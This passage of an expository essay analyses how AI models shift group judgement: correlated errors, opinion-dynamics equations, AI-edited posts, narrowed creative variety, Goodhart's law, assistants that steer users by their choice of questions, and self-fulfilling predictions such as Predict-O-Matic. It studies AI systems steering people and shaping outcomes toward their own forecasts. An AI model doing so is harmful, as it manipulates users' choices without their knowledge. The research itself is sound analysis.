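The trainees' results point to a weakness in the shop example, which assumes that people's own errors are independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested this assumption with people who labeled pictures, people who judged the emotion in video clips, and 6,608 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study. For the pictures, three people were all wrong about the same item 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For both the clips and the forecasts, this happened 2.7 times as often.

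Some of the forecasters' shared errors may have come from seeing each other's forecasts. Two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those who had received different training. The organizers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so something else about the teams could explain why teammates shared more errors.

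If people already share an error, their judgements are less independent to begin with, so consulting a model does less harm and may even help. Suppose all the shop owners read the same trade magazine, so that their first estimates have a correlation of 0.1. Before anyone asks the model, the average of 400 owners is then typically wrong by 6.4 units, compared with 1 if their estimates were independent. The model's effect on this average depends on how its errors relate to theirs. If they are unrelated, giving the model's answer a weight of 0.4 reduces the typical error to 5.5. If the model is always wrong in the same direction as the magazine, the same weight raises the typical error to 7.8.

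A model that learned from human writing might well be wrong in the same direction as people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for evidence of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective numbers, the three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3), so asking a second model for a second opinion would add little independent information.

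However, this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts had nothing in common. If half the events happened, two programs that picked random numbers between 0.3 and 0.7 would have errors with a correlation of about 0.95. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

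Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to the human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast just before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The crowd moved toward the models' answers, but it also moved toward what eventually happened, as forecasters should when news comes in. After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts, with a margin of error from −3% to 7%, so there was no clear sign that the models had influenced it.

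An effect of the size that Spiro estimated would have been significant in this test only 23% of the time. The three models also came out after early 2023, so the forecasters can't have consulted them, though they could have used the first version of ChatGPT. And Metaculus forecasters are hard to mislead as a group. Their combined forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The website combines forecasts by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and a few people who copy a chatbot will hardly change it.

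Finally, Spiro compared the kinds of questions that people and models got wrong. On questions that closed before ChatGPT came out, the crowd overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points, and the models overestimated it too. Across five subjects, the crowd's biases and the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from people. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, whereas one would expect a positive correlation if people were picking up the models' biases. With only five subjects, either figure could be largely due to chance.

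If Spiro is right about where the biases came from, the shops are in the worse of the two magazine cases. The model's answer would tend to repeat the mistake the owners were already making, even though asking it would feel like getting an outside opinion.

### Discussion with a fixed answer

People also talk to one another before they decide. In the simplest mathematical model of this, from the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of other people's opinions and perhaps their own (*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, 2025). If everyone is connected, directly or through others, and opinions don't go round in cycles, the group reaches a consensus. A person's influence is the weight of their first opinion in that consensus, and it depends on whether influential people listen to them. A large group can come very close to the truth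 if people's first opinions are independent and right on average, and no individual keeps a substantial share of the influence.

Now add a model that gives the same answer, a, in every round. If everyone gives it a weight of q, each person's next opinion is

q × a + (1 − q) × (weighted average of people's current opinions).

If we subtract a from both sides, we find that each person's new distance from the model's answer is (1 − q) times a weighted average of the group's current distances. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. So in each round, the largest distance in the group shrinks to at most (1 − q) times what it was, whatever the network looks like.

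Suppose the shop owners have all settled on the correct figure of 100, and then begin giving the model's answer of 110 a weight of 0.1 in each round of discussion. The gap between their figure and the model's shrinks from 10 to 9, then to 8.1. After ten rounds it is 3.5, and after twenty it is 1.2. The model's weight never rises above 0.1, but the owners still end up at 110 because the model is the only participant that never changes its answer. The final consensus therefore depends entirely on the model's answer and not on what the owners originally knew.

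Real owners would probably keep looking at their own sales records. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a version of DeGroot's rule in which people never entirely let go of their first opinion. Suppose that in every round, each owner gives a weight of k to their own first estimate, q to the model and the rest to other owners. Once the group's average, m, has stopped changing, it must satisfy

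m = k × m_0 + q × a + (1 − k − q) × m,

where m_0 is the average first estimate. Solving for m shows that the average has moved a fraction

q / (q + k)

of the way from m_0 to the model's answer. With q = 0.1 and k = 0.3, this is a quarter, so the owners end up ordering an average of 102.5 units. If they had given the model the same weight of 0.1 without talking to anybody, the average would have been 101. The difference arises because each owner hears the model's answer directly, and then again through other owners who have already taken it into account.

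This result requires everyone to use the same k and q, the weights to stay fixed, and the model to keep giving the same answer. It also assumes that everyone has equal influence in the network. If some people have more, the formula describes an average in which they count for more.

Discussion strengthens the model's effect only if it raises the ratio of q, the weight people give the model, to k, the weight they give their own records. If owners who start with q at 0.4 and k at 0.6 halve both to make room for other people's opinions, the average still moves 0.4 of the way. If they make the same room by cutting only k, to 0.1, the average moves 0.8 of the way and the owners order 108 units.

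In both cases, the owners' final estimates become more alike. *The hybrid confirmation tree* treats agreement as evidence that an answer is correct, provided that people are individually more accurate than chance. But agreement is much weaker evidence when the owners agree because they have all heard the same answer, some of them at second hand.

### Edited posts on social networks

People can bring a model into a discussion without asking for its opinion, for example by having it polish their posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this use in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine models edit posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep each author's voice and meaning. They then used text classifiers to score how strongly the original and edited versions supported each position.

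The models' edits shifted posts in similar directions. The models tended to favor gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the results, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). These leanings only partly matched the opinions the models expressed when asked. For example, the models expressed a favorable view of atheism but tended to edit posts against it. So we can't reliably predict the direction of a model's editing bias by asking it what it thinks.

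Tsirtsis and colleagues then add an editing model to Friedkin and Johnsen's equations. In the simplest version, the editor moves every post a fixed fraction of the way toward one position, and leaves posts already at that position unchanged. Suppose it moves each post a tenth of the way, and people give a weight of 0.3 to their own first opinion and 0.7 to the posts they read. The editor's position then has a weight of 0.07 in each person's updated opinion, and the average opinion moves 0.07/(0.07 + 0.3), or 19%, of the way toward it. That is nearly twice the shift in a single post, because people write their next posts after reading edited ones.

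They also ran simulations on real social networks, using the measured effects of one model, Gemma 3. The main network had about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of them used the editor for posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the editor's immediate effect on users' initial opinions. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the editor favored the smaller side.

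This evidence doesn't fully support the announcement's headline, because the simulated users changed their opinions according to a rule that the researchers chose. The size of the effect depends heavily on how stubborn people are. In the simple version, the final shift can't exceed (1 − k)/k times the immediate one, where k is the weight people give their own first opinion. A multiple of 8.9 would require a k of only about 0.1, and with a k of 0.5 there would be no amplification.

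Developers' instructions can matter as much as training. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature on X that lets the chatbot Grok explain a post, using 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate. When a post favored abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements supported the author's position. When a post opposed abortion, most of its statements did. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a guideline about challenging mainstream narratives. This is good evidence that a company can tilt many answers with one sentence, but we can learn little from it about a system that nobody has directed.

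### A model that learns from the discussion

The AI's answer may also change as the discussion goes on. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a DeGroot network includes an AI model that keeps moving its answer toward a weighted average of people's current beliefs. The model adds no error of its own. The final consensus is always a weighted average of people's original evidence, and the model changes only how much each person's evidence counts.

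Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and people talk mostly within their own group. Even without a model, the majority's evidence gets more than two-thirds of the weight in the consensus, and close to four-fifths if the groups hardly mix. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if the model's training gives the majority more than four-fifths of the weight, adding the model always moves the consensus further from the best estimate. Giving the minority extra weight can help, but only when the groups are moderately separated.

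They also find that if a model updates too quickly, no choice of training weights improves the consensus across the whole range of networks and habits of use they consider plausible. Some weights do if the model updates slowly enough.

### Simulated discussions

The mathematical accounts assume that people average numbers. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, instead simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played all the participants and wrote short arguments. Each simulated person rated a controversial statement on a five-point scale, exchanged views with others over seven rounds, and in most versions of the simulation also consulted an AI adviser.

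An adviser told to be neutral changed the final average rating by 0.069 points in mixed groups and by 0.123 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another toward extreme views, and that a neutral adviser pulls them back. If so, the adviser's lean toward the middle would offset an error the group already shared, much as the AI did for the medical trainees. The largest effects came from advisers that were given the person's background and told to agree or disagree. In mixed groups, an adviser told to disagree changed the average by 0.123 points without this information and by 0.211 with it.

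These figures are averages of absolute differences, so they don't show whether the adviser moved different groups in the same direction. Random variation between two sets of discussions would produce some difference even if the adviser had no effect. A language model playing a person may also be easier or harder to persuade than a real person. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses for later studies to test.

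### AI players in human groups

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 127 real people. In each session, 24 players described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new partner each round. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and earned more if the descriptions were more similar. Some of the players were language models.

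As the number of AI players increased, the groups' agreement rose, fell, and then rose again. With three AI players, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. With eight, they were 23% less alike, and with twelve, 15% less. With eighteen AI players and six people, they were slightly more alike than in the all-human group. The group with three AI players settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on words like "triangle" and "square". The people in the group with eighteen were less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with three.

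Chen and colleagues ran only one session for each mixture, so some of these differences may come from the particular people who took part. The AI players also had instructions to earn as much as they could by matching their partners, which makes them a poor example of a system without goals. There was no correct description, so the experiment tests whether AI can steer a group's habits, not whether it makes the group less accurate.

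The AI players' influence probably came from something like a shared bias, though. Their descriptions were already much more alike than people's before the game began, and changed less from round to round. When Chen and colleagues repeated the game with eight players based on a smaller model, those players could not keep their descriptions consistent. The people mostly converged with one another instead, and agreement rose to about the level in all-human groups.

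## How people's own search for good options enlarges a small bias

When people ask a model for a number, its answer limits how far it can mislead them. Shop owners who keep hearing 110 may end up at 110, but not at 150. A small bias can have a larger effect when people choose among options, because they look through many and keep only the one that seems best. If a model slightly favors one kind of option, that kind turns up more often among the ones that seem best, and a longer search makes people more likely to pick it.

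An error in a model's ratings changes people's choices when it favors some options over others. If the model overrates every product by the same amount, the best product still comes out on top. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which AI summaries changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, with a tilt towards the positive. Since most summaries kept the original sentiment, some products probably gained more from the tilt than others.

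Models also take sides on questions that have no correct answer. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 such questions to six models, including whether a small team should build its software on REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user leaned towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through. The replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16% when it had picked the same side. Of the replies that criticized the user's position, 85% did not mention that the model had its own view.

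The models differed a lot. On public policy, Grok 4.6 tended to push the side it preferred, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. These preferences probably come from how developers train chatbots, but a preference affects a search the same way wherever it comes from.

### When the model scores the options

Imagine that each of the 400 shop owners wants a new product to sell. Every product has a true value v, the profit it would bring the shop, and a fame z, which measures how often the maker's name appears online. Both are independent standard normal variables, so they average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and tell us nothing about each other. The model gives each product a score of

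v + 0.3z.

The model gets the profit exactly right but adds a little for fame, perhaps because famous makers came up more often in its training data. Half of all makers are less famous than average, so the model underrates as many products as it overrates. Someone who checked the scores of randomly chosen products would find them right on average.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044. If e_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the highest of n scores averages 1.044 × e_n, and the product that gets it has

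expected fame = (0.3/1.044) × e_n ≈ 0.29 × e_n,

expected value = (1/1.044) × e_n ≈ 0.96 × e_n.

| Products compared | Average fame of the top-scoring product | Its average value | Average value of the best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 3.10 | 3.24 |

An owner who takes the first product that comes along gets one of average fame. If another owner has the model compare a thousand products, the one chosen has an average fame of 0.93, which is higher than that of about 82% of products. The model's preference for famous products is equally weak in both cases, but the second owner has searched through more products.

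Owners have little reason to notice, because they lose only about 4% of the value they could have had. If the preference is a small number c instead of 0.3, fame shifts roughly in proportion to c, but owners lose only about c²/2 of the value. With a preference of 0.1, they lose 0.5% of the value, yet fame still shifts by 0.32 when they compare a thousand products. They would also learn little from experience. With a preference of 0.3 and ten products to compare each time, an owner would need to try about 700 of the model's picks and 700 unbiased picks before the average difference in profit was twice its standard error.

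Differences in the owners' tastes can cancel out. Say half the owners like famous makers and half dislike them, each with a strength of 0.3. If each owner compares ten products without the model's bias, their choices shift by 0.44 in opposite directions, and the average fame of what they stock stays at 0. The model's bias toward famous makers, however, is the same for every owner. If the owners add their own tastes to the model's scores, half have a combined preference of 0.6 and the other half have none. Fame then averages 0.79 in the first group and 0 in the second, or 0.40 overall, nearly as much as if the owners had no tastes at all. Unknown makers would lose sales across the town, even though no owner would gain anything by avoiding them.

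This assumes that the owners look at different products. If all 400 compared the same ten and chose the one with the top score, they would all buy the same product, and its maker might be obscure. The shift towards famous makers would then appear only over many such choices.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Choosing the option with the highest score also leads to disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest is probably partly lucky. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose error averages zero. When an owner compares ten products, the winner's profit falls short of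 its score by 0.13 on average.

The usual remedy, a Bayesian one, is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, which here means dividing every score by 1.09. This prevents the disappointment by making the owner's expectations more realistic, but it doesn't change the ranking, and the owner still buys the same famous brand. To remove the shift, somebody has to find out that the model favors fame and subtract 0.3z from each score.

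The optimizer's curse can occur without a shared bias. If 400 consultants each made independent errors, their clients would all be disappointed, but the products they bought would have no irrelevant feature in common. The model's users shift their choices in the same direction only because its errors depend on the same feature for everyone.

Goodhart's law is a broader idea, based on Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen and equates one of them, regressional Goodhart, with the optimizer's curse. Its example is drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is imperfectly related to skill, so a team that selects hard for height will get some very tall people who aren't the best players.

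In this mild form of Goodhart's law, searching harder still leads to better choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if a measure is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true value keeps rising as the measure rises. Shop owners who compare a thousand products therefore earn more than those who compare ten, despite the larger shift in fame. But in the paper's experiments the true value did not rise steadily, so either the noise was not independent and normal or another form of Goodhart's law also played a part.

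The result depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak when the gap between the two is normally distributed. When very large gaps are more common, as under a power law, raising the measure can make the outcome worse.

This could happen to the shop owners if one product in a thousand had a maker so famous that z was 20. A bonus of 6 would put that product's score ahead of almost any ordinary product's, however little profit it brought. An owner who compares ten products has a 1% chance of finding one like this, but an owner who compares a thousand has a 63% chance. The second owner averages a value of about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for the first, and so does worse by searching more. A loss of this size would at least be easier to notice.

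### When a small preference stays small

A small bias matters less when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler considered a choice among three options whose estimates had a standard deviation of 1. According to their 2007 correction, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. At three units, people choose the best option 98% of the time.

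The shift in fame also depends on how much the products' profits vary. For an owner comparing ten products, the shift would fall from 0.44 to 0.09 if profits varied five times as much, and rise to 1.46 if they varied only a tenth as much. So a model has the most influence over choices between about equally good options, which are also the choices people are least likely to think hard about.

Trying several of the model's top picks and comparing the results also works against its bias, even if nobody knows what the bias is. Two products can both score 2.3, one with a value of 2.3 and a fame of 0, the other with a value of 2.0 and a fame of 1. An owner who tries both and keeps the more profitable one will keep the less famous one. Among products with equal scores, the best is always the least famous. This method is practical only when results come quickly.

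### When the model decides which options people see

People who ignore a model's scores may still choose from its list. Suppose the model scores 100 products in the same way and shows an owner the top five without their scores, and the owner picks one by the color of its box. The chosen product's fame still averages about 0.58, because the owner chose freely only among the five products left after the model had excluded the other 95.

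A short list can be useful even when the program that made it has different preferences from the user's. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses the example of Google Maps, which shows a driver a few routes to choose from. People make mistakes when they compare options, and a driver who might choose badly from all the possible routes can sometimes reliably pick the right one from the app's selection.

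When people ask a model for ideas, it is harder to see what it has left out, because nobody can list all the options. But researchers can still measure whether people who use the model end up with more similar ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book.

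But the stories of people who were offered ideas were also more alike. Their similarity to the average story in their group was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five than for people working alone, whose scores spanned about eight points. Offering up to five ideas instead of one therefore did little to prevent the narrowing. Doshi and Hauser point out that this resembles a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using the model while the group's stories become less varied.

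It may matter whether the AI supplies the idea or just the wording. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing each of their own. Another group came up with their own metaphors and then got help explaining them. The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the others in its group.

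| Help from AI | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Help with explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The AI's suggested metaphors made people's metaphors more alike. Help with the explanations had no clear effect on the metaphors, though the explanations themselves became more alike. Without AI, non-native speakers had a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable once both groups saw the AI's suggestions.

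The suggestions also raised ratings of how apt the metaphors were and how well people explained them by between 3 and 4 points out of 100. Native speakers' metaphors were rated nearly 5 points more novel. A reader who sees one metaphor at a time can find it fresh without knowing that other people have written nearly the same one.

### How variety changes as more people use the model

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how a group's variety depends on the fraction x of people who use the model:

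D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA.

In the simplest version, D_H is the chance that two people working alone have different ideas, D_A is the same chance for two people who use the model, and D_HA is the chance for one of each. With invented values of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.95, variety is 0.90 when nobody uses the model, 0.905 when a tenth of people do, 0.825 when half do and 0.50 when everybody does. A few users can make the group more varied by bringing in ideas that others wouldn't have had, but the same ideas make it less varied once most people use the model.

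In one set of experiments, people wrote very short stories or suggested explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. Variety generally fell as more people used an AI that wrote the first draft or the final version, and it fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. When the AI only offered ideas and people did all the writing, their explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, but their stories were slightly less varied.

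This seems to conflict with Dong and Yakura's result, where it was the AI's ideas that narrowed the group. The results may differ because a metaphor is nearly finished once someone has thought of the comparison, while an explanation or a story leaves the writer more to decide. The two experiments also used different models and tasks. Nguyen and colleagues mixed work from people who had used AI with work from people who hadn't, in different proportions, rather than watching people take up AI over time.

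### Whether different models offer different options

People who use different models may still see similar options. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and found that they often gave similar answers to open-ended requests. It reports detailed results for 25 of them, each of which answered 100 requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

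Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures look worse than they are. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, but two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of such pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs passed this threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study tested whether people answering the same requests would also tend to think of rivers.

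Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. But someone who just asks for a metaphor about time will probably get a river, whichever company's model they use.

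Nguyen and colleagues tested an AI that drew on five models and a range of personas. In most settings, people who used it produced more varied work than people who used a single model. Because the models and personas changed together, we can't tell which caused the difference.

People's goals also affect how similar their choices are. In two randomized trials, Jo and Raghavan (*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026) found that people rewarded for being more original than their peers produced more varied writing than people rewarded for quality alone. The people rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. A shared suggestion attracts everyone who is looking for something good, but people who are looking for something different have a reason to avoid it.

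### When the model chooses the questions

A model can also narrow a choice by replying with a question. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) analyzes this mathematically. In its theory, an assistant divides the options into groups and asks the user to pick one, then divides that group, and so on until one option is left. The user doesn't know the individual options yet but can tell how good each group is on average, and always picks the group with the higher average.

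Suppose a diner would rate four restaurants 10, 6, 1 and 1 after trying them all. If the assistant asks, "The second one, or something else?", the diner compares 6 with the average of the other three, which is 4, and accepts. If it asks about the first restaurant, the diner goes there. Both questions are honest and the diner makes every decision, but the assistant's choice of question determines whether the diner gets a meal worth 6 or 10.

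Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows the user's tastes can steer the user to any option at least as good as the average of all the options, with a single question of this form. It can't steer the user to a worse one, because the average of the group the user picks never falls from one question to the next. The diner, for example, can't end up at a restaurant worth 1. The diner also never has reason, judging by the averages, to wish for a group they turned down earlier, so the conversation feels like steady progress.

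An assistant has less power when it has no information about the user's tastes. Banchio and colleagues show that for any fixed plan of recommendations, there are some tastes for which the assistant gets almost none of what it could have got with that information. Picking recommendations at random in the right proportions guarantees at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount, where n is the number of options. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed plan to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, which works on some customers and not on others.

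This assistant has a goal, since it picks questions for the reward they will bring. But a model with no goal can also steer people if it habitually asks the same question. Suppose many diners have independent tastes, with ratings spread evenly above and below the average, and the model asks each of them whether they want restaurant B or something else. About half will rate B above the average of the others and go there. If they could compare all four restaurants, only a quarter would choose B. With 20 restaurants, the question would still send half the diners to B, compared with 5% if they could compare them all. A fixed question can therefore greatly increase the number of diners at B, although it is a poor way to get a particular diner to a particular restaurant.

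These results depend on people judging "something else" by its average. A diner who already has a favorite among the other restaurants will turn B down and wait for that one. The study also didn't test how real people respond. The assistant's best strategy depends on the user's alternatives as well. If people take the recommendations at face value and have nowhere else to go, the assistant does best to show them only the option it favors. If they might leave, Banchio and colleagues find that it should give every option some chance of appearing.

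## Predictions that change what they predict

In the shop example, the right answer was 100 units whatever the model answered, and anyone could check its answer of 110 against that figure. Other answers change the facts they are about. If a trusted model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. A prediction is performative if people change the probability of the predicted event by acting on the prediction.

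A performative prediction is correct only if it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. If p is the announced probability, the condition is

P(event | answer = p) = p,

and any p that meets it is a fixed point. An answer of 70%, for example, is a fixed point if the event has a 70% chance once people have acted on an answer of 70%.

### One question with three correct answers

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast brings in money and makes everyone work harder, and a bleak one does the opposite. In this example, a success probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate if the oracle announced it.

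Of the three answers, 0.8 is less stable than 0.1 and 0.9. By Heitzig's formula for how the founder and her investors react, announcing 0.75 leads to a true chance of 0.739, and announcing 0.85 leads to 0.855. If the oracle repeatedly corrected its forecast, it would stay at 0.8 only if it started exactly there. A forecast just below 0.8 would fall to 0.1, and one just above it would rise to 0.9.

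Suppose 1,000 founders in the same position, whose companies don't compete, all consult the same model. If its answer is always 0.9, about 900 of them succeed. If its answer is always 0.1, about 100 do. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the results would find no errors in either case. Accuracy limits the model to three answers but does not determine which one it gives, so some other feature of the model, perhaps a habit of caution, determines whether about 800 of the companies succeed or fail.

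King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out that self-fulfilling predictions are hard to notice because they produce no error signal. The predictions come true, so people and machines that learn from results get no sign of a mistake. King and Mertens illustrate this with a 1968 school experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. In fact, they had chosen about 20% of the school's children at random. Eight months later, these children's IQ scores had risen more than the other children's, though later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects. A teacher who checked the test against these results would have thought it was a good test.

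### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true. Suppose a navigation app announces the chance p that a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road more as p rises, so that the true chance is 0.9 − 0.8p. If the app announces 90%, most drivers stay away and the true chance is 18%. If it announces 0%, the road fills up and the true chance is 90%. Only an announcement of 50% is correct. When a higher forecast always lowers the true chance, there is at most one fixed point, meaning a forecast that remains correct after people react to it, so the app can't influence traffic by choosing among several accurate forecasts.

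People often want a forecast to prevent the event it predicts, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out about oracles that look for future risks. If a flood warning leads a town to raise its dyke and the town stays dry, the warning has worked, but it would appear as a miss in a simple record of forecasts. A developer who rewarded an oracle for answers that come true would therefore discourage the most useful warnings. An oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording might even find a phrasing that causes the event it predicts.

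### The older debate about public forecasts

Social scientists were arguing about this long before computers made forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of social events were impossible. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered arguments like Morgenstern's by proving that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

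For a single probability, the proof is easy to picture. Draw a square with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting true chance up the side. A forecast is correct wherever the curve of true chances meets the diagonal. The true chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. (The economists used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers more complicated forecasts as well.)

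Without the condition about jumps, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if every driver avoids the road when the forecast exceeds 50%, and nobody avoids it otherwise, the true chance might be 90% for forecasts up to 50% and 10% for any higher forecast. There can also be several correct forecasts, as in the start-up example, where the curve crosses the diagonal three times.

### Whether a predictor has to look for fixed points

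Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) brought the problem to people who worry about advanced AI. According to the summary in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, a forecasting system meant to maximize accuracy ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. For example, its stock forecasts move prices in the direction it predicts. The story also suggests that such a system might nudge people into becoming easier to predict.

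A system may not do this unless somebody designed it to. Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019) offered money in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* for a good account of what could go wrong with a predictor that treats itself as one more object in the world. Such a predictor would have no special reason to single out its own answer and look for one that makes itself true.

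Some readers objected that training could select for self-fulfilling answers. If developers score a predictor on events that its answers have influenced, versions that happen to give self-fulfilling answers will score well, and training will keep them. This pressure disappears if the developers train the predictor only on events it could not have affected and then freeze it.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how even a predictor with no concept of itself could reach a fixed point. It might have learned that a certain machine's forecasts always come true. When it predicts a future in which that machine makes a forecast, it adjusts the forecast and the events to fit each other until they agree. Or it might simulate a predictor that simulates another predictor, and so on until one of them runs out of computing power. Each predictor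 reacts to the forecast of the one it simulates, which moves its own forecast one step closer to a fixed point.

Ordinary repeated use can have the same result. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance p of a run on a bank. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

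f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the AI first publishes 0.5. The true chance is then 0.476, so it publishes 0.476 next time, and the figure keeps falling until it settles at 0.1. If the AI had started at 0.7, the true chance would have been 0.718, and the figure would have climbed to 0.9. In both cases the AI only ever corrected its last forecast. It had no preference about the bank, yet its first guess determined whether the bank would probably survive.

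### When the best score goes to a wrong forecast

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy may not lead it to a fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. Forecasters are often rewarded using a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score for reporting what they really believe. That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that it fails when the forecast does.

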